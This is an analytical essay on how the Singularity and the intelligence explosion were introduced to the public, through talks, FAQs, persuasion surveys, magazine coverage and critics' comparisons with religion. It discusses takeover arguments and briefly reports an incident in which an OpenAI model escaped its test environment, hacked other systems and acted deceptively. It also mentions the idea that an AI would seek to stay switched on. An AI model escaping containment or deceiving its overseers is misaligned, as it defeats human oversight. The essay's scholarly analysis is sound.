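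Yudkowsky treated the difference between helpful, roughly human minds and Powers as a matter of scale, which his rule allows a writer to change. The difference is much more than scale to someone deciding whether to support the project, who could reasonably welcome a few brilliant scientists but object to a machine that takes the planet apart, however good its intentions. A vague description encourages that person to agree to the first while the writer is planning the second.

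The order of presentation raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky wanted people to feel the appeal of the Singularity before they read about its apparent drawbacks, most of which he expected to turn out to be "moot points". He said it would be unethical to use that appeal to persuade people that there were no risks, but legitimate to use it to help them accept the risks if accepting them was the right conclusion. He admitted that this could look like "leading someone down the garden path", depending on what the correct answer was. So the method is fair only if the author is right, and readers can't judge that without hearing the objections.

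The Singularitarians' own view of the risks soon looked less reassuring. About a year after the *Plan*, Worley wrote in his FAQ that the chances of the Singularity going wrong were "currently seen as high", because nobody had enough experience of building a safe general intelligence. He expected the danger to fall as research advanced. Yudkowsky was honest when he called most of the drawbacks moot, but readers who relied on his judgement could still have been misled.

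Choosing what to tell readers first amounts to withholding information when they are likely to make up their minds from the first document and the missing material would probably change their view. By this standard, leading with nanotechnology or help for the poor is fair, but the level-1 article withholds information because it leaves out the feedback effect, which is the main reason to think AI might escape human control quickly. The article therefore breaks Yudkowsky's own rule, which requires it to preserve "the same risks". He could have fixed this without explaining Powers or doubling times by adding one sentence saying that the author expected AI to redesign itself until it was far more intelligent than people, and belonged to a group that was trying to build such an AI.

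## Plain-language introductions and where readers went astray

The *Plan* of 2000 would have kept the feedback argument out of a newcomer's first article. By 2007 Yudkowsky had put that argument at the centre of the *5-Minute Singularity Intro*, a talk for a small conference. The text is a little over 700 words long, and he admitted that it took about six and a half minutes to deliver. He called the talk an introduction to the Singularity but never defined that word in it, using Good's term "intelligence explosion" instead.

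### Yudkowsky's five-minute talk

He began with the word "intelligence", which many people take to mean skill at calculus or chess, as opposed to social skills. He answered that social skills "reside in the brain, not the kidneys", and asked listeners to think of human beings as opposed to chimpanzees. To support this broader meaning, he argued that people dominate the Earth and did not get there by lifting heavier weights than other species. But this argument is about the past, and doesn't settle how much of an advantage a mind above the human level would gain over people.

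He then said that people would start to improve on human intelligence within the next few decades, by altering the brain, connecting it to computers or building AI. He gave no evidence for the timing.

He explained the feedback loop more carefully. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence "closes the loop". He described a "hypothetical" cycle in which people with better brain-computer interfaces would probably design the next generation of interfaces, and the users of those would do an even better job on the third.

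Two sentences later he dropped the caution and said that if people can improve intelligence "even a little, the process accelerates". He compared this to a pen balanced on one end, which falls as soon as it tilts. The whole case depends on this claim. It is true if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, but he gave no reason to think this happens.

To show what an explosion might do, he used an early version of his scenario in which an AI orders proteins from a laboratory. The AI solves the protein-folding problem, which means working out what shape a protein will take, then emails its DNA sequences to the laboratory and has molecular nanotechnology a few days later. People often ask how a program without a body could affect anything, and the scenario gives one answer. But the first step has turned out to be much easier than the rest. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold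 program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and molecular nanotechnology did not follow. AlphaFold does only that one job, though, so it is a poor stand-in for the general mind he described.

Next he warned listeners not to ask what "an AI" would do. All human minds share one basic design, so they occupy a small dot in the space of possible minds, and AI is everything outside the dot. An AI might feed the hungry or wipe out humanity, depending on how it is made. This is a good argument against assuming that all AIs will behave alike, but it doesn't show how likely any particular behaviour is, because engineers don't choose minds at random from that space.

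He ended by calling this probably the most important issue in the world and asking for help. If the earlier steps in his argument are right, that conclusion follows. He said the effect of extra effort "could be huge", but did not argue that research done so early would be useful.

### Salamon's four claims

In 2009 Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Institute's research staff, gave a longer version as the first talk of a conference. Salamon, in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, made four claims:

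- Intelligence can radically transform the world.
- An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
- An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone and destroy practically everything people care about.
- A controlled intelligence explosion could save them.

She told the audience that she would not use Moore's law or any other model of accelerating change, which kept her argument separate from Kurzweil's.

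Her argument for suddenness relied less on feedback than Yudkowsky's did. Software is easy to copy, so if the first human-level AI could run on an ordinary computer, there might soon be billions of copies. Programmers could also test a change to a digital mind in minutes, whereas raising a changed human takes about twenty years. The copying argument depends on the cost of hardware. She also mentioned a first AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, and a thousand copies of it would cost a billion dollars a day.

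The talks differ most in the third claim. Yudkowsky had said the outcome depends on the kind of AI. Salamon argued that almost any AI would be deadly unless its designers took care to prevent this. She reasoned that a powerful mind will rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging people or their environment would kill them. Some people hope an AI would keep humans as trading partners, but she replied that it could probably design better partners out of the same matter.

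According to a rough transcript, she said in her opening list that an uncontrolled explosion "would kill us" and later that it "could kill us". The argument about rearranging matter supports "could", but "would" also requires that an AI's goals leave people out unless somebody deliberately puts them in. She supported this by comparing values to tastes. People enjoy fruit and dung beetles enjoy dung, and she saw no more reason to expect an AI to share human values than to expect aliens to speak a human language. The comparison is weaker for an AI that learns from human writing, as the models of 2026 do, though such an AI could learn what people value without sharing those values.

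### "Intelligence" sounds like book learning

Yudkowsky opened his talk with chimpanzees because people kept misunderstanding the word "intelligence" in the same way. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he wrote that people hear the word and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money.

His remedy was a story about early humans as an outsider might have seen them. These "Squishy Things" have no claws, armour or venom. Their fingers are too weak to break a tree, and their bodies can't produce enough heat to melt metal. The outsider would have thought it absurd that they might one day make steel, change DNA or walk on the Moon. Guns and money are also products of intelligence, because people invented them.

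The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would be harmless without a robot body, but it leaves out how long human progress took. The first modern humans had brains much like those of the engineers who sent people to the Moon, yet they and their descendants lived for well over a hundred thousand years without metal. The engineers also relied on knowledge that many generations had built up. A reader could reasonably conclude that intelligence is extremely powerful in large groups over long periods, but the intelligence-explosion argument depends on it being powerful over a short period.

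Yudkowsky also noticed that a long list of benefits makes a claim less believable. A trip to Mars excites people, but promising Mars along with a complete theory of physics and cures for cancer, obesity and ageing "just sounds wrong". He answered that humans had already used a single ability to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes and tame fire. This makes the list less strange, but it isn't evidence that a particular project will deliver those benefits.

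### Too many steps for one sitting

In October 2007 Yudkowsky suggested a general reason why people reject unfamiliar arguments. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* begins with hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, whose members all knew nearly the same things. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink water. In such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot.

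Yudkowsky thought people expect every new idea to be one step away from what they already know. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and listeners think the explainers are crazy. For example, a biologist may defend evolution as the simplest explanation. This argument impresses a physicist, who has learned from the history of science to value simple theories. To most other people, it sounds like a minor point in evolution's favour.

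The story about hunter-gatherers is speculation, but his advice doesn't depend on it. He told explainers to start from something the audience accepts and to support each statement before building on it.

This is hard to do in five minutes, and it may not be enough. Suppose an argument has seven independent steps and a listener thinks each is 90% likely to be right. The chance that all seven are right is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so the listener can understand every step and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. An explainer who blames inferential distance for that doubt will miss this. One LessWrong reader decided, after rereading the essay, that an apparent gap in an expert's argument is much more likely to come from inferential distance than from an actual flaw. Readers who applied that rule to every long argument would also excuse the flaws in bad ones.

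Another remedy is to remove steps from the argument. In a later LessWrong discussion of introductory articles, a commenter proposed leaving rapid self-improvement out of a first explanation of AI's dangers. Readers would then need to accept only that people might build a machine with general intelligence and that it might be destructive. A writer could add the intelligence explosion afterwards, as a reason things might be even worse. This shortens the argument for taking care with AI, but it no longer introduces the Singularity.

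A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal that has published a good deal of criticism of transhumanism, reported that acquaintances on both sides of the debate had been looking for a short introduction to the Singularity. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was the standard introduction, but it was long and repetitive. The writer recommended Kurzweil's six-page article in *The Futurist* instead. When a reader suggested Wikipedia, the writer replied that its article was "too scattered and badly written" for newcomers. Someone who read Kurzweil's article would have learned his version, in which the Singularity comes from accelerating change, and might then have been puzzled by Yudkowsky or Salamon.

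### Writers aim too high

Two days after the essay on inferential distance, Yudkowsky described a mistake of his own in *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*. He had written an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a method for updating probabilities from evidence, and thought he was writing for elementary-school children, but the fan mail came from undergraduates, journalists and professors. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle told him of a similar experience, in which an explanation Merkle wrote for academics outside the field became one of his most popular papers among specialists.

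Yudkowsky's introduction included a problem about breast cancer screening. Of the women screened, 1% have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Of every 100 women, on average 0.8 will have cancer and test positive, and 9.5 will test positive without having it, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. When a reader asked whether he had really expected children to cope with this, he replied that he could have followed it at seven. He had assumed that other children would be worse at mathematics, but he had greatly underestimated how much worse.

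He advised writers to aim several levels lower than seems necessary. The evidence is two anecdotes from writers who heard mostly from people who liked their work. One commenter suggested a more reliable method, trying an explanation on people at the intended level to see what they understand.

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser tested drafts of a new Singularity Institute FAQ on LessWrong readers. Most of them already knew the subject, so they had to guess what would confuse a newcomer. One commenter thought the finished *Singularity FAQ* was still "a few inferential leaps past many plausible readers". Many people would not know, for instance, that an emulated brain could in principle run a million times faster than a biological one.

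Muehlhauser asked whether people didn't already understand that a calculator does arithmetic faster than they do. Others replied that this doesn't show that a calculator's parts are faster than the brain's, because it might win only because brains are badly suited to arithmetic. One commenter's 1999 computer had sometimes struggled to emulate a 1990 games console at full speed, but that didn't mean the console had better hardware. Muehlhauser then added a note that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons, but readers still had to work out for themselves why this mattered.

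He also corrected a confusion between definitions in the FAQ, which used "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion but included predictions of other events in its answer about when the Singularity would happen. Another reader objected that the FAQ did not explain terms such as "utilitarian". Muehlhauser replied that it had links for people who didn't know them. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had also relied on links, with the same drawback.

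### Faster is easier to picture than better

Yudkowsky had called better minds the heart of the Singularity, but the AI in his 2007 scenario "thinks enormously faster than a human". Faster thinking is easy to imagine because it resembles having more time. A listener may therefore picture a very fast human, who might seem less dangerous or less useful than the mind Yudkowsky meant.

Salamon tried to convey the difference by asking the audience to imagine teaching quantum mechanics to a cat or taking a goldfish to the opera. She then described AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable pattern that fits its observations. She said AIXI could deduce the laws of physics from a video of the auditorium. She called it a "theoretical toy", and no real computer can run it, because it would need unlimited computing power. The example shows how much information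 a video might contain, but not that any machine could extract it.

She had better evidence from evolution. Intelligence rose slowly until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, people were just clever enough to develop culture. Culture then changed so much faster than genes that people had no time to evolve to be much smarter. If so, humans are close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also close to the most intelligent creatures possible. The argument gives listeners a reason to believe smarter minds are possible even if they can't picture one, though it doesn't show how hard such a mind would be to build.

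### Does each gain get harder?

One draft of Muehlhauser's FAQ included the feedback argument. A commenter recalled first objecting that making a mind more intelligent might become exponentially more difficult, so that the loop would grow slowly or stop at a low limit. They thought the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly answered this objection, but wanted the FAQ to cover it.

This reader had understood correctly. Specialists still disagree about the same question in the dispute over diminishing returns. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes a survey question that states the feedback argument in two sentences. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research, its improvements will speed up technological progress, and within five years progress could be more than ten times as fast. The median respondent gave this argument a 41% to 60% chance of being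 broadly correct, as in earlier results going back to 2016. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also describes AI researchers as divided.

Another commenter asked Muehlhauser to state the obvious objections and link to discussions of them. Someone replied that an FAQ is for definitions and that counterarguments would be out of place. A small poll suggests why an advocate might prefer to leave counterarguments out. In the first round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant read an argument that AI is dangerous, followed by counterarguments. 21 people then lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average.

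The result is uncertain because that first round had only 40 people. They may have thought the counterarguments were good, or they may have become doubtful simply because there were objections. A commenter suggested testing which it was by adding a reply to each objection. Either way, an introduction that leaves out the question of difficulty presents a disputed step as settled.

People also make mistakes in the other direction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories about self-improving AI feel unrealistic to the public partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. The bias is well established, even among educated people. But someone who underestimates the effect of repeated doubling may still be right to question whether the doubling will happen.

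### What the stock analogies get wrong

Introductions to the subject rely heavily on comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for abstract things like crime and illness changed people's behaviour without their noticing. A misleading comparison can therefore do harm even when the writer adds the right caveats.

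The difference between chimpanzee and human brains is fairly small but has had enormous results. That one step can't establish that the next will be just as large, though people are tempted to think so. The comparison also makes it easy to overlook the part culture played, since a person who grew up alone would build very little. And unlike chimpanzees, which did not design humans, people are designing AI and have some influence over its goals.

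The comparison may also persuade fewer people than the writers who use it expect. AI Impacts tested a "second species" argument, that people rule other animals through their intelligence and could lose that position to machines. That argument raised readers' estimates of the danger less than one about change coming too fast to control. About 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is rough.

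The pen standing on its end conveys instability, because after a tiny push it falls on its own. The tilt of a 14-centimetre pen does grow exponentially at first, doubling about every 0.07 seconds. But a pen on its end always falls, while the argument about intelligence is over whether growth will continue at all. A marble at the bottom of a bowl also moves when pushed, then settles back. Ord allows for self-improvement that brings important progress but falls short of an explosion, and a falling pen has no equivalent. The image also suggests that any improvement is enough to start an explosion, but writing, schools and computers all made people better at solving problems without setting one off within a few years.

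A nuclear chain reaction is a better comparison because it has a threshold, below which the reaction dies out. But most people think of a bomb, as Salamon did when she compared controlling an intelligence explosion to controlling an atomic bomb in the middle of the explosion. The reaction in Fermi's first reactor grew slowly enough for his team to stop it. Readers will therefore imagine a faster or slower intelligence explosion depending on which example the writer chooses, even before the writer argues anything about speed. The comparison also makes the threshold seem easy to find, because Fermi's team took measurements as they built the reactor and knew when it would start, which nobody can do for AI.

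Falling dominoes convey that one event can cause a long series of others. But in an ordinary row, every domino is the same size and knocks over one more, so nothing grows. A row in which each domino is larger than the last is closer to the idea. A domino can topple one about one and a half times as tall, so the thirteenth in such a row can be about 130 times as tall as the first. However, someone has to make all thirteen and stand them up beforehand, while in an intelligence explosion the later machines don't exist until the earlier ones invent them. People who picture dominoes may overlook how hard inventing them could be.

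### Testing explanations on the public

The studies below mostly measured how arguments about advanced AI changed people's opinions about its danger. None compared how well people understood different explanations of the intelligence explosion.

Many listeners now accept the step that Yudkowsky asserted without evidence in 2007. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 49% of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. Their idea of it may be vague. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports 2023 surveys in which the median American who expected these things at all put artificial general intelligence two years away, and both human-level AI and superintelligence five years away. Specialists use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" for nearly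 the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that many people were guessing from the sound of the words.

A single written argument has little effect. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 20% of the 500 people raised their estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven texts was a dummy containing only the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music. People rated it the third most compelling, which makes their ratings of the other ten hard to trust.

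A talk seems to do more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the dangers of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections as well, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

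| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern could have arisen because the talk supplied steps that newcomers had been missing, or because newcomers held their opinions less firmly. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard.

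Critics often complain that writers describe AI as if it were a person, and Yudkowsky's talk does this when the AI emails a laboratory. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such wording by giving Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. For each topic, half the readers got a version with phrases like "how they think" and half got one without them. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

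The human-like wording did not substantially change opinions about losing control of AI, replacing human workers or the other subjects in the survey. In a sample of 97 readers, the articles about catastrophe did change opinions. A text's claims about AI therefore seem to affect opinions more than human-like verbs do, at least immediately after reading.

Concrete events may be more persuasive than hypothetical ones. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with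 an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but its summary contains no scores or group sizes. The firm also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction.

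AI Impacts likewise found that an appeal to expert opinion did worst of all its arguments. Yudkowsky's talk credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not rely on warnings from famous people or describe a real incident.

People can believe that a danger exists and still care more about other things. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst. This method compares the messages only with each other, so the losing messages might still have persuaded people who saw them alone. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey from the same month in which 403 Americans rated 16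 concerns about AI. Superintelligence worried the average participant at least somewhat, but clearly less than misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

Experts can be even harder to persuade than the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention the subject. Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. None of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though a moderate effect could go undetected in groups this small.

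Many of these experts did not know the earlier steps of the argument. 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Others recognised an argument they had already rejected. Asked what was wrong with what they had read, one complained that its forecasts of rapid improvement resembled Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's law until computers match the brain. Another wrote that nobody "with a scientific brain" would extrapolate from a graph that way.

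## Press coverage and the comparison with religion

Far more people learned about the Singularity from magazines than from the Singularitarians' introductions. Journalists rarely had room to explain three definitions and an argument about feedback, so they tended to focus on Kurzweil's dates and his hope of living forever. Those parts most resemble religion, and by 2008 critics were regularly making the comparison.

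### From *Wired* to the cover of *Time*

Three months after Yudkowsky published his plan for breaking the news gently, Bill Joy published a blunt warning. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threatened to make humans an endangered species. He did not define the Singularity, though he worried that computers would eventually become more intelligent than people. He emphasised the feedback from self-replication, in which one nanomachine could make many more, whereas a bomb explodes only once. This growth in numbers would be dangerous even if no copy were smarter than the last.

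Karin (2000), the director of a partnership of American supercomputing centres, wrote in July that Joy's article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN. Yudkowsky had hoped to reach Silicon Valley through *Wired*, and had feared that opponents would speak to the public first. Joy gave a large audience an alarming account of the same technologies before the Singularitarians had prepared a mild one, though he wasn't attacking them in particular.

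The Singularity Institute sought publicity through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference co-founded by Kurzweil that began at Stanford University in 2006. The speakers defined the Singularity differently. Salamon, who opened the 2009 Summit, argued for a sudden intelligence explosion and avoided Kurzweil's curves, but the programme could include almost any new technology. At the 2010 Summit, Lev Grossman of Time (2011) found computer scientists alongside a professor of emergency medicine, an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the magician James Randi. The most popular subject after AI was living longer. Grossman called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". This variety gave reporters plenty to write about, but a visitor could easily have left thinking that "the Singularity" meant futuristic technology in general.

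In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), ran a special report on the Singularity. The magazine had a circulation of more than 385,000 (Geraci 2010, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*). *Waiting for the Rapture*, the report's introduction, started from the smarter-than-human definition and gave the feedback argument in one sentence, with each new generation of machines taking weeks or days. It also included the claim that, by definition, nobody can know what comes after the Singularity.

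The writer explained the argument well but dismissed it mostly for reasons unrelated to it, mainly that some believers expected to upload their minds and never die. The introduction doesn't discuss whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, which is the step most open to doubt. It also treats a conscious machine as central to every version of the Singularity, but none of the three definitions requires consciousness, and a machine might design a better machine without being conscious.

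The definition changed again elsewhere in the same report and in blog posts about it. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, began with exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion. Sullivan's blog post *The Singularity* (2008) defined the singularity as the point when AI surpasses or merges with human intelligence. Kottke, in *The singularity*, credited the idea to Kurzweil but described changes set off by smarter-than-human computers, which is closer to Good's account.

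Most of the report's contributors accepted that a computer could in principle equal a human brain, but Geraci found that almost all of them thought this was centuries away, an estimate that now looks far too cautious.

*Rapture for the Geeks*, by the novelist and law professor Richard Dooling, came out that September. Dooling used "singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In its description of the book, the publisher asked how soon computers that double in ability every two years would match people, and whether they would be twice as intelligent two years later. This extends the existing doubling trend past the human level but omits the feedback step in the intelligence-explosion argument.

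*Time* reached the largest audience. In February 2011, every edition worldwide had the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", according to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*. The nearest precedent the article found was a mention on *GQ*'s December 2009 cover, under a picture of the singer Rihanna.

Grossman used all three definitions in his article. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) repeated the one about the speed of technological change. Elsewhere, Grossman described computers more intelligent than people, and wrote that anyone who could predict their behaviour would have to be as smart as they were. He noticed that this didn't fit with the rest of his article, writing that the future beyond the Singularity was unknowable by definition, "but Kurzweil is teeming with theories about it".

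Grossman also gave the feedback argument that computers would take over their own development from slower-thinking humans. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but stopped just before the condition that the machine be docile.

His account of Kurzweil's future includes a time when every hour brings a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs, about 877,000 times the ordinary rate. Kurzweil claimed that progress doubles in speed every decade. If so, it would take almost twenty doublings from the rate in 2000 to reach that speed, which would not happen until the 2190s. The only date on the cover was 2045, so readers had no way to know this.

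Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* described the article as respectful and mostly about Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who wants to cure ageing. People who read to the end would have come across the feedback argument, but the cover was about immortality, which isn't part of any of the three definitions.

### Where "the Rapture for nerds" came from

In evangelical Christianity, the Rapture is when Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". Some critics use it as a refutation of the Singularity, but in MacLeod's novel the nerds do have their Rapture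 and are still conscious afterwards.

The wording soon varied. The novelist Charles Stross said "the rapture of the nerds" in a 2008 interview with *The Guardian*, which Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog. Stross was complaining that careless fiction had turned the Singularity into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". *IEEE Spectrum* used "the rapture of the geeks", and Dooling put a similar phrase in his title. Stross later used his version as the title of a comic novel written with Cory Doctorow.

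The science journalist John Horgan used the comparison with religion as a serious criticism. In his contribution to the IEEE report, which Sullivan quoted at length, he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the wish for transcendence understandable, but thought engineers should be working on problems such as poverty and climate change. In Scientific American's *Why believers in immortality must read Super Sad True Love Story*, he called transhumanism and the Singularity the latest in a long line of "pseudoscientific cults".

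### How close is the resemblance?

Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made a much more careful comparison. He studied popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others, and named their shared outlook "Apocalyptic AI". These writers almost all reject the God of the Bible. Geraci argued that their story nevertheless has the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation:

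| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit learning, then die |
| What will end it | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| When | Soon | Soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified, like an angel's | A robot, and later only software |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as accurate simulations |

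In both cases the change is inevitable as well as good. The last row is meant literally. Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father, who died of heart disease at 58.

Geraci also argued that transhumanist groups, like religions, give members a community, a purpose and a sense of something greater than themselves. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University at a NASA site in California, and it used his books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. In a sympathetic review, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Williams (2011) wrote that if Kurzweil was right, future generations would hold his book as "we hold the Torah in our hands".

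Some of the best evidence for the comparison with religion comes from the Singularitarians' own writing. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, Worley expected "general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering", and wrote that people would live for as long as they liked. He wrote that the Singularity would come as close as possible to Utopia, "maybe even reaching Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. He also called it inevitable and said it would save millions from "an empty death". The religious tone was partly deliberate, since Yudkowsky had told writers in his *Plan* to convey the "holiness" of creating a better mind.

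But the same FAQ also departs from the pattern. Worley did not reserve the benefits for believers, and he hoped that people who were frightened could go on living "Singularity free", much as before. He invited readers to look for holes in the argument. He was also inconsistent about whether the Singularity was inevitable, writing that if it had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it.

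Looser comparisons with religion would fit almost any prediction. First Things published *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* in 2011, the day before a date that some Christians had set for the Second Coming. Its first point is that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment. Eclipses also happen at specific moments, and Kurzweil had defined the Singularity as a period. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, includes threats of damnation among the parallels. If promises of paradise and warnings of disaster both count as religious, so does any forecast of enormous change, including one of nuclear war.

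The religious label can also hide differences in method. Geraci counted Hanson's essay in the IEEE report as one of two "advancing faith in the Singularity". Hanson had extrapolated from the doubling times of past economies. That may be a bad way to predict the future, but unlike a revelation, it can be checked.

### Why the idea attracts people

The comparison is most useful for explaining the idea's appeal. Many people want to escape death, see an end to suffering and take part in something important, and Kurzweil's version offers all of these to readers who can't believe in heaven. In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Doctorow couldn't decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief. He compared Kurzweil's promise to a promise that people who live rightly will survive to see their souls leave their flesh. For Kurzweil, living rightly included taking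 up to 200 pills and supplements a day to stay alive until the technology arrived.

Geraci's stronger claim is that these hopes come from Judaism and Christianity in particular. He supported it by comparing the West with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow objects to have a spiritual side, Shinto priests have blessed factory robots, and books about robots don't promise an escape from the body. The comparison is suggestive, but two cultures are a small sample. Geraci also admitted that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds, so his explanation came after the fact. *IEEE Spectrum* opened with a simpler explanation, that people in every culture have wanted to overcome death.

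The magazine suspected that hope had distorted the forecast, since the predicted period was "so conveniently short" that the forecasters could expect to benefit. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Solomonoff fits this suspicion less well, because he would have been between 96 and 150 at the dates his milestones gave for human-level AI. Two examples are too few to show how common the bias is, but anyone who accepts the 2045 date on Kurzweil's word has a reason to check his data instead.

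### The "fourth meaning"

In his 2007 essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky complained that a fourth meaning, which he called "apocalyptism", was spreading. It starts, he wrote, when someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, misses all three arguments, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen. Such a rumour gives no reasons that anyone could test. He found apocalyptism even more annoying than the mixing of the three schools.

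After seeing the *Time* cover article, a blogger wrote in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) that faster technological progress would bring in "a new era of... something". The post then mentions the Rapture joke and the view that the movement is a secular religion. The blogger kept the core claim about accelerating change but did not say what the change would lead to, although Grossman's article had explained that computers would begin to improve themselves.

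Bad summaries weren't the only cause of the comparison with religion, though. *Waiting for the Rapture* got its title from a writer who understood the feedback argument. Someone who read Worley's FAQ directly would also have come away with Utopia and Apotheosis. Yudkowsky was right that the fourth meaning leaves out all three arguments, but the Singularitarians had helped to create that meaning.

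### Horgan's interview with Yudkowsky

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2008, the year of the IEEE report. Horgan wrote in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly "because I assumed he was a disciple of Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil". The mistake was understandable, since Kurzweil had co-founded the Institute's conference and a younger Yudkowsky had used the speed of computers to predict a Singularity in 2021.

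Horgan later questioned Yudkowsky again, in writing, and asked how his views differed from Ray Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky replied that AI is a software problem, so nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will arrive. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines or from copying the brain. He thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with smoothly accelerating progress. He also denied that things would turn out well by default, and said it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times".

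These answers remove much of what Geraci's comparison depends on. Yudkowsky offered no date, no merger with machines and no guaranteed good outcome. The comparison still applies to the belief that an enormous change is possible and to the group of people who consider it their duty to prepare for it. Refuting Kurzweil's timetable would not have affected Yudkowsky's argument, but Horgan had judged "the singularity" as a single idea in the IEEE report.

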